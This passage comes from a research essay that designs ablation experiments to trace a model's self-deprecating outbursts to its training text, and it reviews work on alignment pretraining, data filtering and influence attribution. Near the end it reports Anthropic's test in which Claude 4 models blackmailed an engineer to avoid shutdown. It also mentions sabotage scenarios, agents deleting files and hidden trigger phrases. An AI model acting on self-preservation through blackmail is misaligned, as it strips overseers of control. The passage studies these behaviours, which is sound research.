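Removing text therefore changed a tendency, which is encouraging for anyone planning to remove despairing text from training data. But adding good examples changed it far more than removing bad ones did. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI may have had no preference either way.

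The experiment also lacks two controls that an ablation of frustrated text would need. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics card for AI training. Their error bars show variation across eight prompt wordings, not across training runs. They also didn't train any of the four main models with an equal amount of random text removed, so some of the drop from 45% to 31% could come from removing and repeating documents, whatever their content. That effect would have to be large to explain a drop of 14 to 18 points, but only a control could rule it out.

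The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, based on Ai2's public data for OLMo 3. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. A text can therefore have opposite effects on a base model and the finished assistant, so an ablation should include tests of both.

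OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is a less encouraging follow-up. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on maths and coding. On the original questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. On agent tests, including impossible coding tasks, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

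Impossible coding tasks resemble the situation in which Gemini produced its self-deprecating outbursts. An ablation that measured outbursts only with multiple-choice questions could show an effect that disappears when the model has to fix code.

### Removing knowledge, and removing a tone

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used models of the same size and filtered out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. First, a blocklist flagged every document with at least two suspicious terms, so over 90% of documents needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then select which flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

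The strictest version of the filter used no classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one format of biology questions, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. After 10,000 steps of further training on the missing biology, they still had not reached the unfiltered model's level.

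Despair may be harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left the finished model easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. Tice's filtered model is a partial counterexample, but the concern may still apply to self-deprecation, since calling oneself an idiot requires almost no knowledge.

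The closest published result for developer text is about toxicity rather than despair. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) retrained a model on the Pile, leaving out one category of text at a time. The table shows the change in a combined score for toxic writing, where a negative number means the writing was less toxic.

| Category removed | Share of the corpus | Change in toxic writing |
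|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 |
| Code | 19.1% | +0.6 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2 |

Removing code that made up nearly a fifth of the corpus had almost no effect on toxicity, while removing books reduced it the most. One of the three measures behind the toxicity score has a margin of error about as large as its changes, so the ranking is rough. The result still counts against the theory that a model's outbursts come from programmers' writing, and it fits the idea that a model can learn a despairing character from novels. A fair test should therefore include a model trained without fiction, or at least without the despairing parts of it.

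### Learning a construction without seeing it

Linguists have run this kind of experiment for longer, to test whether a model can learn a grammatical rule without *direct evidence* (sentences that use the rule), from *indirect evidence* (other text from which it could be inferred). In filtered corpus training, researchers remove every sentence with a certain construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the missing construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of subjects modified by a prepositional phrase. Filtering had little effect overall on the models' judgements of what is grammatical, so they had evidently learned from indirect evidence.

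Sindlinger and colleagues summarise a similar finding by Misra and Mahowald, whose models handled phrases like "a beautiful five days" without ever having seen them, because the corpus contained related constructions. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found the opposite, using training text with invented words added rather than text removed. A model that had read "X loves herself" learned to treat X as female, but one that had read only "X helping the child loves herself" did not.

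Sindlinger and colleagues ran their own ablations on a much larger corpus than the earlier studies used, and most had a strong effect. The exception, which is relevant to outbursts, was the rule for quantifiers after "there". Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 23 points in a corpus of 68 million tokens but by only 7 points in one of 5.6 billion. The researchers suspect that the filter missed some examples. If it misses the same share at every size, the larger corpus contains about 80 times as many missed examples, which may be enough for a model to learn an easy rule.

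The indirect evidence for despair could be a combination of two kinds of document, neither of which is suspected text: those in which people apologise after a failure, and those in which people insult themselves after a divorce or a bad haircut.

### Defining and filtering the suspected text

An ablation needs a definition of the suspected text that two readers would apply in the same way. A reasonable definition would cover passages in which people insult themselves or despair of themselves soon after failing at a task while programming or playing a game. "This compiler is garbage" and "my team is useless" don't count, because the anger is aimed at something or someone else. Each passage also needs to be labelled "developer" or "gamer", with a rule for people who are both, such as someone whose home-made game keeps crashing.

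The two-stage pipeline from *Deep Ignorance* would suit this task. A blocklist of phrases such as "I'm an idiot", "I give up" and "what is wrong with me" finds candidates, and a classifier then checks whether the surrounding text describes a failure. The blocklist has to be broad because the classifier only processes passages that match it.

Removing the whole document would also remove the technical discussion around the outburst, which could make the model a worse programmer. Removing only the passage avoids this but leaves threads in which people reply to something that isn't there. A third option is to leave the passage in place and drop its tokens from the loss, so that the model reads the outburst as context but isn't trained to write one. It could still learn something from the replies, so removing the passage is the cleaner test.

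Suppose the suspected text makes up 0.5% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or 50 million tokens. A filter with 90% recall removes 45 million of them and leaves 5 million. At 200 tokens per post, that is still 25,000 posts. If the filter's precision is 50%, only half of what it removes is suspected text, so it removes 90 million tokens in total.

A stricter filter, with 99% recall and 10% precision, would leave only 0.5 million tokens of suspected text, or 2,500 posts. But it would remove 495 million tokens, about 5% of the corpus, most of it harmless. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. For outbursts, it would be best to test both filters. If only the strict one made a difference, that would suggest that the small amount of text the looser one misses is enough for a model to learn the habit.

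The recall figure is uncertain. To estimate it, readers have to label a random sample of the corpus, not just the passages the filter flagged. Among 20,000 random passages, about 100 would be suspected text. If the filter caught 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be about 83% to 94%, so the amount left in the corpus could be from 3 million to nearly 9 million tokens.

### Five versions of the corpus

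The basic experiment has five arms. The split between developers and gamers in this table is invented.

| Arm | What the researcher removes | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 0 |
| No developer text | Flagged passages by developers | 70 million |
| No gamer text | Flagged passages by gamers | 20 million |
| Neither | All flagged passages | 90 million |
| Random control | Unflagged passages from the same sites | 90 million |

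The random control has to match the 90 million tokens that the filter removes, not the 45 million that are actually suspected text. Its passages should come from the same sites in the same proportions and have similar lengths and dates. Otherwise, a difference between the arms might come only from removing informal writing, recent writing or short posts.

An even closer control would remove passages that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared, which probably include people swearing at a compiler or calmly admitting a mistake. If removing the suspected text made a difference and removing these passages didn't, the researcher could attribute the effect to self-insults rather than to bad moods in general. O'Brien and colleagues also used cleared documents, as replacements for removed ones, to keep the amount of science in the corpus about the same.

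Every arm should train on the same number of tokens. The researcher can replace the removed text with new text from the same sites or, as Tice and colleagues did, repeat some of the remaining text. Because less than 1% of the corpus needs replacing, the choice probably matters little as long as the same method is used for the random control.

Two more experimental arms would make the results easier to interpret. One would exclude self-insults by anyone, including characters in novels, to test whether indirect evidence is enough to cause outbursts. The other would include twice the usual amount of suspected text. If outbursts became more frequent when the text was doubled and less frequent when it was removed, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger than with either result alone.

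### Calming and amplifying post-training

All five models then need the same post-training, because even data that look harmless can change a model's behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports 6,575 fine-tuning datasets, most with about 150 ordinary-looking examples, that bring out behaviours unrelated to the examples. When machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and tried to predict the behaviour, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading a fine-tuning set is therefore not enough to rule out an effect on despair.

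The researcher should post-train every model twice, starting from the same base model each time. The first run should use data that makes the model calm. Ai2's public data for OLMo 3 would do, since OLMo 3 is calm. If that isn't enough, preference pairs are a better addition than examples of calm replies. *Gemma Needs Help* found that training Gemma on 650 calm replies mixed with ordinary conversations did not reduce its frustration, even on number puzzles.

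With calming post-training alone, the experiment could easily miss a real effect, because outbursts might be too rare in every arm to show a difference. According to the supply-and-selection explanation, the suspected text affects the model's behavior only when later training brings out what the model learned from it. The second version of post-training should therefore amplify emotional replies.

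Amplifying the outbursts without spoiling the experiment is difficult, because the obvious method trains the model on despairing text. That method takes preference pairs like the ones that calmed Gemma and swaps the labels, so that the despairing answer becomes the preferred one. A model that had never seen a frustrated programmer's writing could learn the habit from these answers, and the difference between the arms would disappear.

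A safer set of pairs would prefer the more personal and apologetic of two replies, with no self-insults in either. The experiment would then test whether models trained on the suspected text go further than the preferred replies and insult themselves. Another method uses only the model's own writing. Each model writes eight replies to a rejection, a judge picks the most and least emotional, and the model is trained to prefer the most emotional one. If a model doesn't write despairing replies, this procedure has little to amplify. The number of rounds must be small and fixed in advance, however, because enough rounds might make even a very rare reply common.

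### Measuring despair alongside coding skill

The main test would follow the rejection protocol from *Gemma Needs Help*, and a control would replace the rejections with neutral remarks. A second test would use coding tasks where the only feedback is a failing program, as in Gemini's July session. For each conversation, a judge would record whether any reply reaches a frustration score of 5 and, separately, whether the model insults itself.

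Other signs of distress are also worth recording, because they don't all rise and fall together. Jhaveri and colleagues found that after a final neutral turn, their model's frustration score had fallen but the model still described its own mood as negative. It also misbehaved in 65% of test scenarios after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral turns. For a coding agent, the equivalent misbehaviour would be deleting files or abandoning the task.

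Coding skill should be measured separately because it can interfere with the comparison. A model trained without 70 million tokens of developers' writing might be slightly worse at programming. It would then fail more often, and since failure sets off outbursts, it might have more of them despite training on less despairing text. Conversely, a model that programs better would have fewer outbursts only because it failed less often.

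The simplest solution is to make every model fail equally often, either by giving it impossible tasks or by having it add only the next remark to prepared logs of failed attempts. The researcher should also report ordinary coding scores next to the rate of outbursts. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that filtering would lower those scores only slightly. They removed about 9% of the original training text, and the filtered model averaged 48% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one, though none of the benchmarks tested programming.

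### How many responses and how many models

Suppose the rate of outbursts is 6% with the full corpus and 3% without the suspected text. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent responses per arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97] / 0.03² ≈ 745.

To keep the responses independent, each conversation should supply only one score, and the conversations should cover many different tasks.

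Even 745 independent responses would show only that two particular models differ. That difference could come from the random seeds rather than the corpus. The experimental unit is therefore the trained model, and each arm needs several models trained with different seeds.

Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the true rate between seeds, k the number of models per arm and m the number of responses from each model. For rates around p, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

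√( (2/k) × [σ² + p(1 − p)/m] ).

Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. If σ is 1.5 percentage points and each arm has one model, the standard error can't fall below 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points. A true difference of 3 points would then be at most about 1.4 standard errors.

Ignoring the second term, the number of models per arm is

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 3² ≈ 3.9,

so at least four. This assumes that the researcher already knows σ. If he has to estimate it from the same few models, the number rises to five or six.

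Sampling 5,000 responses from each of the four models is better than splitting the 745 responses between them. With 186 responses each, every model's rate would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points, as large as the spread between seeds, and the experiment would need eight models per arm. With 5,000 each, the sampling error is 0.3 points, and generating the extra text takes far less computing power than training another model.

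The 1.5-point figure is invented, so a sensible start would be to train the full-corpus arm four or five times and measure the real spread. Reusing each seed in every arm may also help, because matching models would then start from the same weights and read the shared documents in the same order. Some of the random variation might then cancel out when the researcher compares them.

Small models make it practical to train five arms with four seeds each. If computing time grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, Tice and colleagues' figure of 20,000 hours for one run implies about 53 hours for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. All 20 runs would then take roughly 1,050 hours, about a twentieth of the time for one of theirs.

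### Floor effects in models too small to be agents

A model of that size could barely write a working function, let alone read an error message, change the right line and try again. It might not notice that it had failed. The rate of outbursts would then be close to zero in every arm (a floor effect), and the experiment would show no difference whether or not the imitation account is true.

Sampling more responses only partly solves the problem. If the rate with the full corpus is 0.4% and removing the suspected text halves it, the formula gives about 11,700 responses per arm instead of 745, not counting variation between seeds. Many of the high-scoring responses from such a small model might also be gibberish that the judge misclassified as a breakdown.

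In the grammar experiments, for example, Sindlinger and colleagues removed reflexive pronouns from the corpus of 68 million tokens, and accuracy on them rose by 3.6 points. With 5.6 billion tokens, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy by 25 points. The smallest model had hardly learned the rule even with the examples, so removing them could not lower its accuracy much. Anyone who tested only that model would have wrongly concluded that the examples didn't matter.

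Researchers can avoid the floor effect by measuring probabilities instead of waiting for outbursts. As with the paired influence queries, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to a self-insult and a calm admission after the same failed attempts. This works on base models and small models, and it can detect a change even when the model would write neither sentence in practice. But as OpenAI's follow-up showed, the relative probability of two prepared options may have little to do with what an agent writes. The comparison would be a useful early test, but researchers would still need to observe outbursts.

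The other option is to train a larger model, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained on 210 billion tokens. By the same proportional estimate, training one such model takes about 1,700 hours, and training twenty takes about 33,000. That is expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* lacked the skills for agentic tests, so it is more realistic to test the models in conversations where their answers are rejected than on autonomous coding.

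A much cheaper compromise is to change the text only in mid-training. Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents during the last 9% of base model training was enough to produce most of the effect. A researcher could start from one capable public checkpoint and train several copies with different mid-training data. But the checkpoint's pretraining data would already have included the suspected text, so a null result would be only weak evidence against the imitation account.

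Before training anything, researchers could also give the same logs of failed attempts to the filtered and unfiltered models that Tice and colleagues have released. The blocklist used for the filtering targeted evil machines from science fiction, along with AI in general, so comparing the models would be a rough test of the theory that Gemini learned its outbursts from gloomy fictional robots.

### How to read the results

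The table lists the main patterns that the five arms could produce after amplifying post-training.

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Fewer outbursts without developer text, no change in the random control | Frustrated developers contribute to outbursts |
| Fewer outbursts without gamer text, no change in the random control | Frustrated gamers contribute to outbursts |
| Fewer outbursts only when both are missing | Either kind of text is enough to teach the habit |
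| An equal drop in the random control | Informal writing matters, or the removal procedure does |
| Many outbursts in every arm, with no clear differences | The suspected text isn't needed, or too much of it remained |
| Almost no outbursts in any arm | A floor effect, which leaves the question open |

A positive result would support the imitation account but would not show that imitation explains every outburst. If the rate fell from 6% to 3%, half of the outbursts would still need another explanation, such as rewarded apology or despairing characters in fiction. If the rate fell only after amplifying post-training and was close to zero in every arm after calming post-training, the result would fit the supply and selection account.

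A null result can be consistent with a real effect. With four models per arm and a spread of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the measured difference. If the measured difference were zero, removing the suspected text could still lower the outburst rate from 6% to 3.4%. The researcher should report this interval, because readers could otherwise take "no significant difference" to mean "no effect".

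A null result could also be due to text that the filter missed. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 stories out of 6,000 were enough to teach GPT-4.1 a conditional habit, and the filtered corpus would still contain 25,000 frustrated posts. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning a finished model is very different from pretraining, but it is reason enough to do the extra runs with the strict filter. If outbursts were still as common with only 2,500 posts left, and also after removing self-insults from fiction, it would be hard to argue that the model was imitating people who despair.

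Removing the text could also make outbursts more common. Tice and colleagues' model that was trained on more text about misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training, and they suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If despair works the same way, post-training meant to calm a model might be less effective when the model's earlier training included little despairing text. An increase in outbursts would count against the simple version of the imitation account, and it would be a reason not to filter frustrated people's writing out of a corpus.

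### Several experiments in one training run

Since each training run is expensive, it makes sense to get more than one answer from it. The arms already do this to some extent. They include every combination of keeping and removing developer text and gamer text, so each model counts towards both questions. The average effect of removing developer text is

½ × [(everything − no developer text) + (no gamer text − neither)],

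where each name stands for that arm's rate of outbursts. With four models per arm and σ = 1.5 points, the standard error of this average is 0.75 points, compared with 1.06 for a comparison of two arms. The average can mislead, though. If the rate is 6% in the first three arms and 3% only when both kinds of text are missing, the formula gives a modest 1.5 points for developers and the same for gamers. The truth would be that removing either kind alone does nothing.

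Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run, on topics such as memorisation, test questions that leak into training data, and hidden trigger phrases. Together, the experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, 1.8% of the corpus, and barely affected the model's overall performance. Five repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the original conclusions.

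This worked because each experiment measured a different outcome. Leaked test questions affect scores on those questions but have little effect on whether a model remembers a random string of characters. Removing developer text and removing gamer text both affect the rate of outbursts, so training one model without either wouldn't separate their effects. An experiment that removes despairing text could still share training runs with other researchers' experiments on watermarks or arithmetic, which would split the cost.

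A researcher could combine several experiments on despair by using tracer phrases like those proposed for the fine-tuning stories. Invented posts by developers, gamers and violinists would be added to one corpus, with a different phrase for each group, and the phrases would be rotated between runs. Because the same model would produce all three phrases, much of the variation between seeds would cancel out, and fewer runs might be enough. The ablation would still be needed, since this design adds text instead of removing it.

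Another technique from the same run could show how much text it takes to produce the habit. Every 1,000 training steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts, then added more or fewer documents about them to keep that probability near a target. The same procedure could adjust the number of despairing posts until self-insults after a failure were as probable as they are in a model trained on the full corpus. If that took 1,000 posts, a filter that leaves 25,000 in the corpus could not prevent the habit.

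The three groups of posts might reinforce each other, since all of them show people despairing after failing. If so, the researcher could still use the phrases to trace individual outbursts to their source, but couldn't divide the total rate of outbursts among the groups. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose checking for such interactions before the main run by continuing the training of an existing model with the experiments included. They found negligible interactions among their own ten experiments, but experiments that all concern despair would be much more likely to interfere with one another.

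## What can be shown about frontier models

Small training runs could show that text by frustrated people can cause outbursts, but Gemini is a different and much larger model. To trace its outbursts, a researcher would need its training corpus, its weights and preferably the checkpoints saved during training. Outsiders have only Gemini's replies to their prompts, though for Gemma they also have the final weights. Researchers who work on OLMo have all three, but OLMo hardly ever has outbursts. Google has all three for Gemini and Gemma, so its main constraint is the cost of the experiments.

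### Estimating what a closed corpus contained

A model's weights reveal a little about its corpus. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated how often terms had occurred in pretraining from a model's internal activations. They used facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, plays, trumpet. Let s be the activation at the subject and o the activation from which the model predicts the object. For some relations, one formula works for nearly every subject:

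o ≈ W s + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b come from eight examples. To test the formula, the researchers edit the activation for Miles Davis so that it should lead to "guitar", then check whether the model predicts that. The share of successful edits measures how well the formula fits the relation.

The fit depended strongly on frequency. In OLMo 7B, it was consistently good once the subject and object had appeared together about 1,000 times. The researchers therefore trained a regression on OLMo to estimate frequency from the fit, then tested it on GPT-J, an older open model, as though GPT-J's corpus were private. Merullo and colleagues report that 65% of the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the regression used only output probabilities. Some estimates were far off. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was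 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

An outsider could try this method on Gemma, but not on Gemini, whose activations are private. It wouldn't count the self-insults in either model's training data, because it covers only factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, and a failed build has no single correct continuation. At best, it might indicate whether the data covered a subject, for instance by testing whether Gemma links video game characters to their weapons. But Gemma could have learned those facts from fan wikis instead of gamers' chat, and how often a text appears in the data doesn't show what it caused.

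Outsiders can also guess the corpus. To rank training text for Llama 3 8B, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) assumed that Meta had trained the model on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and scored about 51 million tokens of it. The paper checked the rankings by training the model for one more step on the top passage and measuring how much more probable the query became. This test measures the passage's effect on the model now, so a passage that Llama had never seen could also pass.

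If the weights are private too, researchers can use a similar open model instead. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that substitutes with a similar architecture remain useful even when their size differs. Even models with random weights gave scores with meaningful patterns. This is slightly worrying, because an untrained model has learned nothing from any document, so rankings must partly reflect resemblance between texts.

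Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how deleting sentences from prompts affected different models. The models agreed less about which sentences mattered (median agreement score 0.45) than about the answers. The experiment concerned prompts, not training data, but the result is a reason to doubt that an open model's outbursts would have the same sources as Gemini's.

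### What a full ranking would cost Google

Google could rank Gemini's own training documents by influence. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to compute the gradient, so the total is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Every document needs a gradient, so scoring the whole corpus costs about as much as training on it. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of OLMo 3 7B, this is

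6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

That would take about 220,000 hours on an H100 at the speed of the training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need almost 50 times as many hours.

For a similar price, Google could retrain the model once without the suspected text, which would be a much more direct test. The advantage of a ranking is that Google could reuse the gradients for other queries, if it could store them. Each gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, a gradient for the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Storing the gradients for 6 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 84 million terabytes.

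Compressing each gradient to 10,000 numbers with a random projection reduces this to 120 terabytes but adds noise. If the gradients have length 1, the typical error in a dot product is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a frustrated post with a true score of 0.005 would be indistinguishable from noise. An average over thousands of posts would be less affected. Compression saves little computing, because the model still has to process every document.

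Scoring a sample of one document in 1,000 would take about 220 hours instead of 220,000. If one document in 100,000 contained the suspected text, the sample would include about 60 of them, enough for a rough average. But it would almost certainly miss any particular document, so it couldn't be used to test whether Gemini had recalled a specific post. Sindlinger and colleagues, who also scored only part of their corpus, acknowledge that scoring the rest might have changed their results. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, mentions that TrackStar has been applied to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens. By the formula above, one pass over that much text takes about 3% of the computing needed for the full 7-billion-parameter ranking.

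Researchers could choose the candidate documents with a keyword or embedding search instead of at random. They would then score only documents that resembled an outburst, which would favour the imitation account.

Scoring by region saves a different part of the work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, add up the gradients of all the documents in a group S before applying the inverse Hessian, so that they need this expensive step only once per group. In the notation used earlier for influence functions,

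I(S, q) = ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ*), summed over every z in S.

The formula is linear, so it gives exactly the sum of the separate scores. It therefore misses the interactions it is presented as capturing, and underestimates group effects just as badly as adding the scores separately. A regional score also can't show which documents within the region matter.

All these figures assume that Google scores the documents with the finished model. Tracking how the habit formed would require saved checkpoints and the exact order of the data. Nishida and colleagues had 154 checkpoints for each Pythia run and sampled 1,000 examples from each interval between them. They treated every example in an interval as though the model had read it at the starting checkpoint. In a 70-million-parameter model, the resulting estimates correlated at 0.95 with the exact calculation late in training but only 0.62 early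 on. Since trait directions can form very early in pretraining, the estimates may be least reliable when the capacity for despair appears.

### Using small models to predict large ones

Google could reduce the cost much further by working with a small model, provided the data affected small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a small model a lower loss generally did the same for the largest one, even when the small model had only 57 million parameters and used 175 times less computing. The 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less, predicted the largest model's losses poorly on two of the six test sets.

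The small models were often informative even on tasks where they answered no better than chance. This is encouraging for ablations that compare probabilities in models too small to be agents. However, the ten datasets differed from one another far more than two corpora that share 99% of their text. The study also measured loss on fixed passages, whereas a finished assistant writes its outbursts itself.

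Khaddaj and colleagues traced individual training examples only in image classifiers. Rankings from a model 1,000 times smaller were almost as good as the large model's, but neither model's rankings were accurate. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the correlation between predictions and the results of retraining was 0.19 for the small model and 0.21 for the large one.

Later work found that a small model's verdict can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original gave better results, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order. To see why, consider a single step of size η, which changes the test loss by about

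−η a + ½ η² b.

Here a measures how well the gradients of the training and test text agree, and b reflects how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. As an invented example, suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. When η is 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 with A and 0.0079 with B. When η is 0.1, it falls by 0.05 with A and 0.07 with B, so B is now the better dataset.

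Very low learning rates make the second term negligible. At these rates, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. A model trained this way learns slowly, so it is better suited to comparing the probabilities of prepared sentences than to producing outbursts. In an ordinary ablation, it would be sensible to repeat at least two arms at another learning rate.

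Some influence rankings also transfer between models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), researchers rewrote the training examples that OLMo 2 1B had ranked as most or least influential, then trained larger models and models from other families on them. The effects were still clearly different from those of rewriting random examples, though they were sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than when researchers used the trained model's own ranking.

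*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving tone, a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues on toxic writing. They used EK-FAC in a 160-million-parameter model to rank documents by their influence on toxicity. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They then scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic text, and penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters, and tokens chosen with the small model also worked in the larger ones. But all the models were trained on the same corpus, so it is unclear whether the findings would carry over to Google's models.

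Some evidence also counts against relying on small models. *TiKMiX* reports that the most useful kinds of data change with model size and over the course of training. When Grosse and colleagues traced the assistant's stated wish not to be shut down back to training texts, they found quite different texts for their small and large models. Small models are a reasonable guide to how a large change in the data affects a loss, but none of these studies tested whether small models predict how a frontier agent reacts after many failed builds.

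### Text that the model wrote itself

All these methods look for a document that somebody wrote before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text. A basic version changes the parameters after each attempt by

learning rate × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(attempt | task).

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a task instead of documents written by people. If Gemini calls itself a fool during an attempt and then fixes a bug, the update can make both the insult and the fix more likely. A search of the pretraining corpus would not find that attempt.

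A standard result shows how reinforcement could turn a rare habit into a common one. Suppose that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal outcome is then

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

If outbursts make up 0.1% of the starting model's replies and receive 0.5 more reward than other replies, then with β = 0.1 their odds increase by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show how supply and selection could combine. Without the extra reward, the share would have stayed at 0.1%. The increase also depends on the text that led the starting model to produce outbursts, even though the model wrote every reply that was rewarded, because the reward can only multiply odds that are already above zero.

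The source of the outbursts is harder to trace when a developer trains a new model on an earlier model's output. The fine-tuning data may then contain expressions of despair written by the earlier model, or it may pass on the habit through subliminal learning without containing any visible despair. Tracing the habit to its source requires the earlier model's training attempts and the rewards they received, which even the developer may not have kept.

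### OpenAI's goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models developed one such habit, increasingly mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

Staff first looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT had a selectable "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses from the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

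OpenAI then compared attempts at the same reinforcement learning tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As these words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many more mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

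The reward comparison is strong evidence because it held the task constant and examined the reward itself. But OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only that reward removed. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change mattered. OpenAI's explanation also starts with a model that already mentioned goblins occasionally, and OpenAI doesn't trace those early mentions to any pretraining text.

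Google could do the same for Gemini's outbursts, which it publicly explained only as a looping bug, by comparing the rewards for attempts with and without self-insults. The attempts would need to have the same outcome as well as the same task, because those with self-insults probably fail more often. Otherwise, a reward based only on whether the code works could appear to penalize self-insults. Self-insults are also harder to find with a list of words than mentions of goblins are, so Google would need a judge model to identify them.

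### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

Anthropic traced a different behaviour to pretraining. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* (Gulf News) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is the same type of claim as the imitation account, except that the models would be imitating science fiction instead of frustrated programmers.

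In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: training meant to make Claude behave well had rewarded the wrong thing, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour the third. Anthropic's version for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, also attributes the behaviour largely to the pretrained model.

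Part of the case is that Claude's safety training used almost entirely chats without tools, while the blackmail test involved an agent. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was partly imitating an AI character learned from other training data, although it doesn't show which texts.

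The researchers also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AI. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they are first trained on different documents.

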